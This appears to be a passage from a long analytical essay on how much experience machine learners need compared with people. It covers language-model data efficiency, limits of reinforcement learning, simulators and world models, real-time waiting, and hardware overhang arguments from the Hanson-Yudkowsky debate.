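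The tests cover things a child might know, and don't include tasks such as giving a legal opinion or writing a working program. A model has to pick the grammatical sentence from a nearly identical pair, form the past tense of an invented verb such as "veed", or keep track of what is in several boxes as someone moves things between them. In the first contest, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. At least on these tests, then, much of the usual gap comes from how developers train their models.

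Entrants can also train their models on the same text more than once, much as a game-playing program replays its experience. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that more passes had improved results the year before. They capped the total at a billion words, or ten passes, partly for that reason and partly because children don't hear the same sentences dozens of times.

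Children may learn efficiently because they see what people are talking about and adults correct them, but similar help has not improved the models so far. The BabyLM organizers added one track with pictures and an interaction track, where a larger language model could teach the smaller one. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry in the interaction track beat the text-only models and no entry with pictures beat the organizers' own baselines. This is weak evidence about children, since captions are a poor substitute for being surrounded by real objects. Many entrants tried putting easy text before hard text, but Charpentier and colleagues found that changes to the network or the training objective worked best.

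### The figure of one millionth

Dwarkesh Patel makes a much larger claim in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, where he puts the sample efficiency of today's models during training at one millionth of a person's. He gives his arithmetic in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, another 2026 essay. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while companies train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio is 50,000 for ten trillion tokens and 500,000 for a hundred trillion, so a ratio of a million would take 200 trillion. Elsewhere in that essay, Patel gives a range of thousands to millions.

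Measuring R properly would require choosing a skill and a level that both learners reach, then counting the experience each needed from a comparable starting point. Patel instead divides everything a model reads by everything a person hears. The model's reading covers medicine, tax law and dozens of languages, and nobody learns all of that from 200 million words. He cites no study that measured the ratio for equal skill, and the controlled comparisons give smaller ratios.

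The starting point matters just as much. Patel says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Replies to this kind of comparison, such as the forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, point out that the teenager also brings years of earlier learning. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours. Gigaflow's simulated drivers had 9,500 years of experience, so R is about 4 million if only the driving practice counts and about 900 if childhood counts too:

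| Skill and what counts | Person | Machine | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, deep Q-network | 2 hours | 38 days | About 460 |
| Atari, EfficientZero | 2 hours | 2 hours | About 1 or less in half the games |
| Language | Under 100 million words | 1,000 to 10,000 times as many | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Driving, practice only | 20 hours | 9,500 years | 4 million |
| Driving, with childhood | 93,000 hours | 9,500 years | 900 |
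| All words | 200 million | 10 to 100 trillion | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| All words and senses | 10 to 100 billion tokens | 10 to 100 trillion | 100 to 10,000 |

The driving rows are rough, because Gigaflow's cars didn't have to see the road and nobody tested how little experience they needed. Patel thinks real self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than a teenager, even counting the teenager's childhood.

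The last row uses Patel's estimate of what a person takes in through all the senses. He doubts that this information matters much, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. But blind and deaf children still learn through their other senses. Their intelligence shows that a person can do without one of these senses, but not that sensory experience as a whole contributes little.

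He has a better answer to people who attribute human efficiency to evolution and earlier learning. Innate structure might explain why a model needs trillions of tokens to catch up with people, he argues, but not why a model that has caught up still learns new skills so slowly. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, yet AI companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grade answers. This comparison is fairer because both learners start with an education. But it doesn't show how few examples would have been enough, because a company will keep buying data as long as doing so is profitable.

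Making models bigger reduces the data they need, but only up to a point. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula for a model's prediction error L:

L = L₀ + a / N^α + b / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the error that no model can remove. The estimates are 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. When a developer divides a fixed amount of computation optimally between N and D, the weights' term is β/α, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the weights' term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the error. The model would then need about 8.5 times less data, since 1.82^(1/0.28) is about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve. The formula describes one way of training one kind of network, so a better method could have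 a different curve too.

Learning can be fast even when R is very large. If a company trains a model on ten trillion tokens in three months, R is 50,000 by Patel's count. But the hardware processes text about 4 million times as fast as a person takes in words, so the model finishes long before a child would. Text is unusually favourable because the experience already exists and the machine only has to read it.

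### One bit per attempt

A machine that learns by trial and error has to produce its experience itself, and, as Turing recognized, each reward gives it very little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it succeeded provides, on average, this many bits of information:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Learning only whether an attempt succeeded gives, on average, 1 bit of information when the probability of success is 0.5 and only 0.08 bits when it is 0.01. The length of the attempt doesn't affect this amount, so a three-second game and a year-long project both give at most one bit on average.

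Suppose an agent has to set up a server with ten on/off settings, and only one of the 1,024 combinations works. Each attempt takes a million tokens and ends with a test that passes or fails. At 100 tokens per second, one attempt takes nearly three hours. If the agent tries combinations in random order, it needs about 512 attempts on average, or two months of continuous work. A colleague could give it all ten settings, or ten bits of information, in one sentence. Running 512 copies of the agent at once could cut the wait to a few hours, but the total work would be the same.

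Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied this reasoning to language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), where RL stands for reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model can learn up to about 16 bits from each token, the number needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Later in training, when the model can predict most of the text, Ord estimates that it can learn about 3 bits from each token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets a pass or a fail learns less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents on tasks that take people about an hour and a half, he guesses that each attempt uses a million tokens, so the agent learns less than a millionth of a bit per token.

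Ord checked his figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he puts at about 10^12 weights and 10^13 training tokens. At 30 bits per weight, it could store 3 bits per token. But Morris and colleagues found that a weight can hold only about 3.6 bits, which weakens the check because it would leave room for only 0.36 bits per token. Even that is hundreds of thousands of times more than a long agent task provides per token.

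Ord's ratio of up to a million compares how much a machine could learn per unit of computation under two ways of training. It is easy to mistake for Patel's ratio, which compares a machine with a person, but neither ratio is evidence for the other.

Ord also says his figures are only upper limits on what a model could learn and may matter less than they seem to. A score for partial success can carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Some bits are also more useful than others, since learning whether an attempt worked nearly always helps a model, while learning the exact wording of a hasty internet comment does not.

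The one-bit limit also applies only to the reward, and an agent can learn from the rest of its experience. People who spend a year on a failed project usually learn a lot more than the fact that it failed. In the server example, an error message might show which setting is wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses that message only if it helps the agent succeed in the same attempt, but an agent that writes itself a note, or learns to predict what its actions lead to, can use it in later attempts.

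Ord attributes the success of reinforcement learning to the depth it produces in a narrow area. He says practice at one Atari game usually interfered with others, though DeepMind had hoped it would help. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose in advance. He therefore expects heavy use of reinforcement learning to improve models mainly at the tasks their developers choose. If he is right, E for general intelligence would have to include separate practice for many skills.

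### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed measurements of how this kind of learning scales in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), mostly to train a model with 8 billion weights on maths problems.

In their standard set-up, the model tries 48 problems 16 times each between updates. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and the program subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is −0.5, so the successes count as +1.5 and the failures as −0.5. If all 16 fail, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. When the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 85 percent of cases. One pass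 through the roughly 52,000 problems takes about 1,000 updates, or 768,000 attempts, each up to 14,000 tokens long. The rewards from the whole pass contain at most 96 kilobytes of information.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the share of unseen problems that the model solved, P, to an S-shaped curve:

P(C) = P₀ + (A − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computation used so far, P₀ is the starting level and A is the ceiling. The model has made half its possible gain when C reaches C_mid, and B sets how steeply it improves. For the settings of the longest run, A was 0.645, B was 1.70 and C_mid was 10,909 GPU-hours. By the formula, the model makes 93 percent of its possible gain in 50,000 GPU-hours, 98 percent in 100,000 and 99.95 percent in a million.

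If a job requires solving 70 percent of such problems, E is infinite for a model with a ceiling of 64.5 percent, because it will never qualify, however fast the hardware. But the ceiling depends on the design. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent in one comparison, and a larger model reached 71 percent. Some methods that looked better early on also had lower ceilings, so early results are a poor guide to final performance.

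The curve has predicted well when extended a short way. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares it with a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount, with no ceiling. Both laws fitted the data almost perfectly, because the levelling-off usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. When extended to twice the computation, their predictions were highly reliable in maths but less so in coding and planning. Nobody can safely use either law to predict the effect of a thousand times more practice.

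In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared extra training with letting a finished model think longer about each question. Using OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models, he estimated that it takes 10,000 times more training computation to match the gain from 100 times more thinking. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that these data are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become substantially more efficient since those models. It also points out that training can enable a model to do tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of thinking.

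### Learning from a few examples

A trained model can also learn much faster than its training would suggest. If a user types three invented nouns with their plurals, a language model can often form the plural of a fourth. R for this small task may be close to 1. Some people argue that the inefficiency of training hardly matters because this in-context learning is what counts. Patel agrees that in-context learning has been improving as companies do more reinforcement learning, but doubts it will extend to work such as building a business from scratch.

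The ability itself takes a lot of experience to acquire. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to test their small models by putting instructions in the input instead of training them further for each test, but found that 100 million words were too few for the models to learn reliably this way. They cite earlier work showing that the parts of a network needed for in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times as many words as a BabyLM model may use. So a language model needs far more than a childhood's worth of text before it can learn from a few examples, which children can do early.

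Another reply is that training happens once and every copy benefits. If a company trains a model on ten trillion tokens and people use it in a billion sessions, the training comes to only 10,000 tokens per session. Patel accepts that this can make even ludicrously inefficient training profitable. But spreading the training over many sessions doesn't bring the first capable model any sooner, because that model still needs the full E, and T doesn't depend on how many people use it afterwards.

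R itself may be falling, but researchers' measurements of the rate vary widely. About six years after the deep Q-network, EfficientZero came close to its results with 500 times less data, an improvement of about 2.8 times per year. For language models, Patel isn't sure there has been much progress in recent years, and thinks companies have mostly added more and better data. The usual figures for algorithmic progress, such as the 30 percent a year that Cotra assumed and the tripling that Epoch AI later found, measure computation. A way to do the same training with less computation would improve those figures without reducing the experience needed.

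If R for language is 10,000 and falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, it will reach 1 in about nine years. If it improves by 30 percent a year, it will take about 35 years. Neither rate comes from measurements of how much text a model needs. A method that works for Atari, where a program can try every button and see what happens, may not work for learning from stored text.

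## Experience that faster hardware cannot hurry

Even a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would have to wait for some of its experience. An apple tree takes years to bear fruit, and a lawsuit can take as long, no matter how fast the observer thinks. Silver and Sutton conceded this for physical experience. This wait is the most serious objection to the argument for fast machine intelligence, because faster chips don't shorten it.

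### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made the best-known version of the objection in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. He criticized the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a story in which a smarter-than-human AI appears on the internet, works out how proteins fold within hours, orders some proteins by email, and has nanotechnology two days later. Kelly thought not much would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He argued that nobody can find out how cells age by reading the existing literature and thinking hard, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. Someone has to do experiments, and cells grow at their own pace. He expected people to build fast simulations of cells eventually, but they would still have to check those simulations against real cells.

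Part of the story has since come true, and it gives some support to both sides. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, and much faster. But it had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years. It could learn quickly because they had already done the slow experiments.

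Kelly's essay accepted that a machine smarter than people might well exist by 2045, and asked what it could achieve after that. Such a machine might have to wait for a cell culture to grow, just as a brilliant biologist does. This objection weakens the argument for fast learning only if becoming intelligent also takes experience that faster hardware can't speed up.

### Learning on real tasks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closer to saying this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they predict that AI will transform society over decades. They expect progress to depend on feedback between research and everyday use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a research lab develops superintelligence in relative isolation.

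In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan discusses the reason with Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report. As they both understand the claim, a travel-booking agent or a self-driving car has to encounter real failures to learn from them. Developers must wait for these failures, and customers may not want to experience them. Narayanan thinks systems can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers always having to write a rule for each one, but often only while doing real work inside real organizations. In slides for a World Bank event, he wrote that learning from the internet was over and that AI "needs to learn by doing". His example was self-driving cars, which took decades.

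He also distinguishes between how hard it is to collect data and how much harm mistakes do. A reader can ignore a mistake in a research report written by an AI tool, but a shopping agent that makes a mistake may spend the customer's money. Trial and error works badly when mistakes are very harmful, even if there are plenty of opportunities to try.

Not all the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe are relevant here. If a hospital takes five years to approve a diagnostic program, patients wait, but the program may already be as good as it needs to be. Slow adoption limits learning only when the program can't get the same lessons elsewhere.

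Cotra suspects that it often can. She worries that companies will build a general, flexible learner almost entirely from simulated environments and their own internal use. Narayanan said that significant generalization from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his view. The Gigaflow drivers are weak evidence of this kind. They did well on recorded real traffic after learning only from self-play, but that test was also a driving task run in a simulator.

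### Practice that can start over

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that machines need more than a clear score to master a skill. They must also be able to practise on many identical copies of the task and restart them. He calls skills that allow this "grindable". His main example of a score not being enough is computer use, where an agent operates websites and apps as a person would. It's easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item, but he says progress has been much slower than in coding.

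A developer can give a thousand agents their own copies of the same software project and compare their attempts, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. Developers can build imitations of popular websites, but this currently takes a lot of work. Patel expects AI to become good enough at programming to build them, and thinks computer use may then improve quickly. He also mentions other possible causes of the slow progress in computer use, such as a shortage of good training data that includes images, so the example doesn't prove his point.

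Court cases, new businesses and elections are much harder to simulate. They take months or years, and nobody can run the same one twice. Suppose a legal agent wins a case after calling a surprise witness, and we want to know whether the witness made the difference. In a simulator, the agent could repeat the trial without the witness, but in real life it has to compare different cases with different judges and juries. If calling such a witness raises the chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, it takes about 390 cases with one and 390 without to detect the effect reliably, by a standard calculation.

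Developers also rarely get a learning method right the first time. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) notes that training an agent on a new problem can take numerous tries even in a fast simulator, while collecting data in a clinical trial easily takes months. Twenty tries take less than seven hours if each lasts 20 minutes, but ten years if each lasts six months.

Patel concludes that machines will need to learn such skills from very little experience. AI companies are betting instead that enough practice on grindable tasks will produce an agent that can handle the other tasks too. Patel calls this an open empirical question, and he's right that nobody has tested it at the scale the companies have in mind.

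### The arithmetic of waiting

Computer engineers have a formula for what happens when only part of a job gets faster. It comes from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors would help less than people hoped. If a fraction f of the job can't go any faster and the rest goes S times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / S)

For a machine that needs 20 years of experience, the total time would be:

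| Share that must happen in real time | Rest is 1,000 times faster | Rest is a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 days | 10.5 minutes |
| 0.1% | 15 days | 7.3 days |
| 1% | 80 days | 73 days |
| 10% | 2 years and a week | 2 years |

If 1 percent of the experience has to happen in real time, speeding up the rest another thousandfold saves only a week. At 10 percent, learning takes at least two years on any hardware. That is still short compared with a childhood, so on these numbers the objection lengthens the estimate but doesn't refute the argument.

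But the table assumes that the machine needs no more experience than a person. If it needs a thousand times as much slow experience, the 73 days become 200 years. Sample efficiency therefore matters most where a simulator can't help. Nobody knows f for general intelligence either. Its value is close to zero for proving theorems and may be close to one for learning to run a company.

### The longest chain

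Amdahl's law is too pessimistic if the slow experiences don't depend on one another. A thousand copies of a machine can each spend a year running a different company, and together they gain a thousand years of experience in one year. What matters then is the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another. If W is the total amount of real-time experience, L is the length of that chain, and k is the number of copies, the time T needed for the real-time part satisfies:

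the larger of L and W/k ≤ T ≤ L + W/k

With a thousand unrelated companies, W is 1,000 years and L is one year. If the machine must instead run them in ten rounds of a hundred, using the lessons of each round in the next, L is ten years. Adding copies reduces W/k but leaves L unchanged.

More volunteers can shorten some of the waiting in a drug trial, but not all of it. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech tested their Covid vaccine on about 43,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. The researchers needed enough infections to compare the two groups, and 170 volunteers eventually fell ill. With twice as many volunteers, they would have reached that number in roughly half the time. But the two doses were three weeks apart, and the main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least a week after the second dose, which was 28 days after the first. A larger trial can't shorten that wait,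 or the year it takes to find out whether the protection lasts a year.

Some steps can start before the previous ones finish. Drug developers usually complete a small safety trial before starting a larger one, partly because the larger trial needs the right dose and partly because failure is expensive. During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies overlapped these stages, and one vaccine went from its first human trial to emergency approval in under eight months. A machine's developers could overlap stages too if they accepted more risk and wasted effort.

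A learner can also save time by using an early sign of the result, but early signs can mislead. Doctors used to give certain drugs to heart attack survivors because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict death. In a trial reported in 1989, researchers counted deaths and found that two of the drugs had increased them.

### Training in an inaccurate simulator

A good enough simulator removes most of the waiting, but a robot that has learned to grip an object in simulation may drop the real one because the object's surface is more slippery or the motors respond a little late. Roboticists call this difference the gap between simulation and reality.

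One way to deal with it is domain randomization, in which the program trains in many slightly different simulators instead of one. It looks for the weights w that maximize:

average of R(w, ξ) over randomly chosen ξ

Here R is the total reward, and ξ stands for settings such as friction, weight and motor strength. A robot that can cope with a wide range of settings is more likely to cope with the real ones, even though nobody has measured them exactly.

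The best-known early demonstration was OpenAI's robot hand, which learned in 2018 to turn a block to a requested position. Its network trained in a simulation that varied the block's size, the friction, the strength of the motors and much else. The network had a memory, so it could adapt to the conditions as it handled the block. On the real hand, it typically managed 13 turns in a row before failing, while a network trained without the variations typically managed none.

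With the variations, OpenAI's program needed about a hundred years of simulated experience instead of about three, which increased the training time on the same computers from an hour and a half to 50 hours. Fast hardware let OpenAI make up for not knowing the hand's exact properties by training on more simulated experience. A year later, the company used about 13,000 years of simulated experience to teach the hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The hand completed only 20 percent of the hardest scrambles, and a conventional program chose the moves.

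Domain randomization works only if the designers vary the right things. *ASAP* (2025), by Tairan He and colleagues, used real experience to correct the simulator instead. The researchers trained a humanoid robot in simulation to copy athletic movements such as jumps, then recorded what the real robot did. Next they trained a network Δ to adjust each simulated action so that the simulator's prediction matched the recording:

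real next state ≈ simulator(state, action + Δ(state, action))

The robot then practised again in the corrected simulator and followed the movements more accurately in reality. But the recordings were hard to collect because the motors overheated and two robots were damaged. The team had too little data to correct all 23 joints, so on the real robot they corrected only the four ankle joints. Real experience was still scarce, but each recording allowed far more practice in the simulator than the robot could have done itself.

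### Learned world models

Nobody knows how to write a simulator for most of what people do, but a machine could try to learn one from recordings. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* describes these learned simulators, called world models, as central to Silver and Sutton's plans.

The clearest example is Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented in 2025. They wanted an agent to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. This takes a person about 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers started with about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and trained the system in three stages:

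1. A network learned to predict the next pictures on the screen from the previous ones and the player's actions.
2. The agent learned to imitate the human players and to recognize when it had completed a task.
3. The agent practised by reinforcement learning inside the network's predictions.

When the researchers put the agent in the real game, it found diamonds in 0.7 percent of hour-long attempts. It made an iron pickaxe, which a player needs to mine them, in 29 percent. The diamond rate is low, but impressive for an agent that had never played the real game. Practice inside the model also produced better results than imitation alone, so the agent learned more from the recordings than how to copy the human players.

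Dreamer 4's world model runs at about the same speed as Minecraft itself. On one high-end chip, it can generate about 21 frames per second for a person to play in, and the game runs at 20. Dreamer 4's result therefore didn't come from a very fast simulator, and any gain in total experience has to come from running more copies. The model does allow practice to restart from any recorded moment, as often as the developers like.

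Errors in a learned model can build up. If each predicted step has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious mistake, a 100-step prediction has a 37 percent chance of containing none. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Dreamer 4 limits this problem by practising in short stretches that begin with real recordings. But a learner rewarded inside a model may find actions that work only because the model is wrong, and it can discover the error only by trying them in the real world.

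Minecraft is also far simpler than the real world. Companies already sell more ambitious models, and Google Cloud's *Build safe, adaptive physical agents* advertises DeepMind's Genie 3 and Nvidia's Cosmos as places for robots to practise. According to The Decoder, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thinks world models could be the future of AI but sees cost and technical difficulties as the biggest obstacles.

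### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, have since founded companies that differ over simulators. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's London-based company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round at a valuation of $5 billion. Announcing a computing deal with Google Cloud (2026), Ineffable says it is building a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge from its own experience, without relying on human data. It expects the system to rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them.

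Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital, an investor in Ineffable, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", with no pretraining or imitation. NVIDIA, which is helping to design the infrastructure, also refers to models that learn through simulation and experience. Ineffable is therefore giving up the head start that AlphaProof got from human text. Huang and Lin cite the precedent of Go, where removing human games from training produced a much stronger player.

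Go is a weaker precedent than it looks, because its simulator is the game itself. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. In a simulator, it could derive only the laws the programmers put in. It might find unnoticed consequences of those laws, and these could be extremely valuable in engineering, but it couldn't discover that the laws were wrong. It would need a collider for that, as Kelly said. Mathematics is much more promising, since a proof checker doesn't approximate anything.

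No public evidence yet shows how well Ineffable's approach works. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found no papers, benchmarks or demonstrations. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, described Ineffable in June as having grand ambitions and no product.

According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two researchers, who founded Oak Lab in July 2026, believe that the world will always be far too complicated for any agent or simulator to capture in full. They call this the "big world hypothesis". An agent's knowledge can therefore only be approximate, and the agent has to keep updating it. In The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data*, Sutton calls any simulation of the world "microscopic" and says that nobody can have synthetic data for other people's minds.

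A small example shows why constant updating can help. Suppose a program predicts a shop's daily ice cream sales with a single number. The shop sells 10 a day in winter and 20 in summer. The best fixed prediction is 15, which is wrong by 5 every day. A program that keeps adjusting its number to recent sales will nearly always be close, even though it includes nothing about seasons. A larger program could include the calendar and stop adjusting, but if Sutton and Javed are right, it will always leave something else out. Silver, Sutton and Anna Koop showed in 2007 that a learner that keeps adjusting can beat the best fixed solution even when the rules of its world never change.

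The big world hypothesis is very plausible, because every agent is a small part of the world. But a simulator can still be useful, since it only has to include what matters for the skill being learned. Rudin and colleagues' simulator left out almost everything in the world, and their robot still learned to climb stairs. Sutton's objection is stronger for skills that depend on other people, because nobody can list in advance everything about them that might matter.

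Sutton also objects that when people decide which synthetic data to create, they bring human judgement back into a process that should do without it. The Next Web points out that his criticisms are weaker in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers.

The two companies' plans could be combined, since an agent can start in a simulator and continue to learn outside it, but they have different implications for speed. Ineffable needs enormous computing power to generate experience. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that Oak Lab hopes to run an agent on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. If most of the useful experience comes only as fast as events happen in the world, such an agent might lose little by computing slowly.

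### Learning more from each observation

One might reply that machines could still learn quickly because a better reasoner needs fewer observations. Suppose one of 1,000 ingredients kills a cell culture, and each culture takes a month to grow. A careless experimenter who tests the ingredients one at a time will need about 500 months on average, or 42 years. A better one can find the lethal ingredient in ten months by putting half of the ingredients into one culture, seeing which half contains the lethal one, and halving the list again each month.

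An even better experimenter finishes in one month. She gives each ingredient a number and writes it in binary, as a string of ten zeros and ones. She prepares ten cultures at once. The first contains every ingredient whose first digit is 1, the second every ingredient whose second digit is 1, and so on. A month later, the pattern of dead and living cultures gives the culprit's number. She runs as many tests as the experimenter who halves the list, but she can run them all together because none depends on the result of another.

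So intelligence can replace a lot of waiting, more than Kelly's essay suggests. But even a very intelligent experimenter needs at least a month to get the answer, unless existing data already contains it. The method also depends on exactly one ingredient being harmful and every test being reliable. If two ingredients are harmful only in combination, the experimenter may need more rounds.

There is good evidence for this reply in fields where someone has already collected the data. AlphaFold learned more from known protein structures than biologists had, and EfficientZero learned Atari games with hundreds of times less play than the deep Q-network needed. Neither result shows that a machine could learn to run a business from a handful of examples, since much of the relevant information may never have been recorded.

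### Real experience in bulk

Widely used systems can also collect real rather than simulated experience from many places at once. If a million copies of an agent each work eight hours a day, they gather 8 million hours of experience daily, or about 4,000 years of full-time human work.

Self-driving cars show how much this can help. If cars kill people at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is:

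P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used this to calculate how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would need to drive 275 million miles without a death for 95 percent confidence. Driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, a hundred cars would take 12.5 years and ten thousand would take about 46 days. But if a crash leads the developers to change the software, they may have to start counting again, with a new round of driving that can't begin until the change is made.

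There is already evidence that a deployed AI system can learn this way. In September 2025, the software company Cursor described how it trained the model that suggests programmers' next edits. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day and learned from whether users accepted its suggestions. Cursor needed only an hour and a half to two hours to release a new version and gather the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 percent more often. These are the company's own figures, but the method clearly works for small decisions that users judge within seconds.

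Patel thinks AI companies mostly waste this opportunity. He argues that a model can only learn what organizations really need, and what mistakes it tends to make there, by being deployed in them. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has read many case studies but has never been allowed to do an internship. To use the experience, a company must get permission to learn from its customers' work, tell good results from bad ones, and pool what the model's copies learn.

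Feedback cannot arrive before the result it describes. Cursor could update its model several times a day because its users responded almost immediately. If a million agents each started a business, their developers might learn in a year which strategies had worked. They would then need another year to find out whether the next version of the agents did better.

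## Whether fast learning would make intelligence arrive suddenly

Rudin and colleagues' four-legged robot learned to climb stairs in under 20 minutes in 2021. Four years later, Seo and colleagues' humanoids learned to walk on rough ground in 15 minutes. The formula T = E / (s × k) gives only the training time once a working method exists, so it leaves out the years of research between these two results.

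General intelligence therefore arrives T after the method is ready. Fast hardware can make T very small, which would make the arrival sudden but not necessarily soon. If researchers need another fifty years to find the method, intelligence will still be about fifty years away. One well-known argument suggests that the later it arrives, the more sudden it may be.

### Spare hardware

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked what would happen if software were the last thing needed for machine intelligence. Computers would keep improving while researchers searched for the right method. By the time they found it, they would have far more computing power than the method needed, a surplus known as a *hardware overhang*. They could use the surplus immediately to run the new learner faster, make it bigger or run many copies. Salamon (2011) made the same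 point about speed, and added that software can be copied.

Suppose a learner needs twenty years of experience to match an adult. This year, the richest project can afford to run one copy at human speed, and the computing power it can afford doubles every two years. If researchers find the learning method this year, they start with one copy and add hardware as it gets cheaper, and the learner has its twenty years of experience after about six years. If they find the method twenty years from now, computing power will have doubled ten times, a factor of 1,024, and the learner will need about a week.

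The late discovery produces a competent machine fourteen years later than the early one, but with a week's warning instead of six years'. (The week assumes that none of the experience has to happen in real time.)

Sandberg (2010) concluded in *Why early singularities are softer* that people who expect the software to be easy should expect machine intelligence to arrive early, with its growth limited at first by the supply of new hardware. Those who expect the software to be hard should expect machine intelligence to arrive late and very suddenly. He thought it was difficult to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition.

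The argument for fast machine intelligence holds only if that intelligence arrives both soon and suddenly. This is possible only if there is already an overhang, meaning more than enough hardware to run a program that nobody knows how to write. There may be one, since even at the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation, one of today's largest data centres could run a few thousand human-level learners in real time.

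Sandberg's evidence that software was the main limit has held up poorly. He pointed out that since 1970 hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Two years after he wrote, a neural network trained on graphics chips won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and since then more computing power has fairly reliably made AI systems more capable.

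### One discovery or thousands

An overhang of unused computing power builds up only if the method is discovered all at once. If it is discovered in hundreds of pieces, developers use each piece on the hardware available at the time, so little overhang builds up.

The economist Robin Hanson argued for the piecemeal view in a 2008 blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected self-improving machines to advance very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them further, and plans to continue in private until it can take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work.

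The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and early forms of hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would help it build better tools, and he saw earlier than almost anyone what those tools would be like. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

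Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart's team and the human brain largely to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's mouse saved his engineers some time, but unlike a machine that does research, it couldn't think of the next invention. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and he didn't see why AI systems should have more of this advantage than teams of people with tools.

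Yudkowsky was right about what makes an AI researcher different from a mouse. But his reply doesn't reduce the number of insights required, and some of them may come only from using the product. Lumpiness, one of the factors on Hanson's own list, describes their disagreement well. He called a design "lumpy" if its quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. If the design of a general learner is lumpy, somebody may find the crucial choice late and have plenty of spare hardware to use it on.

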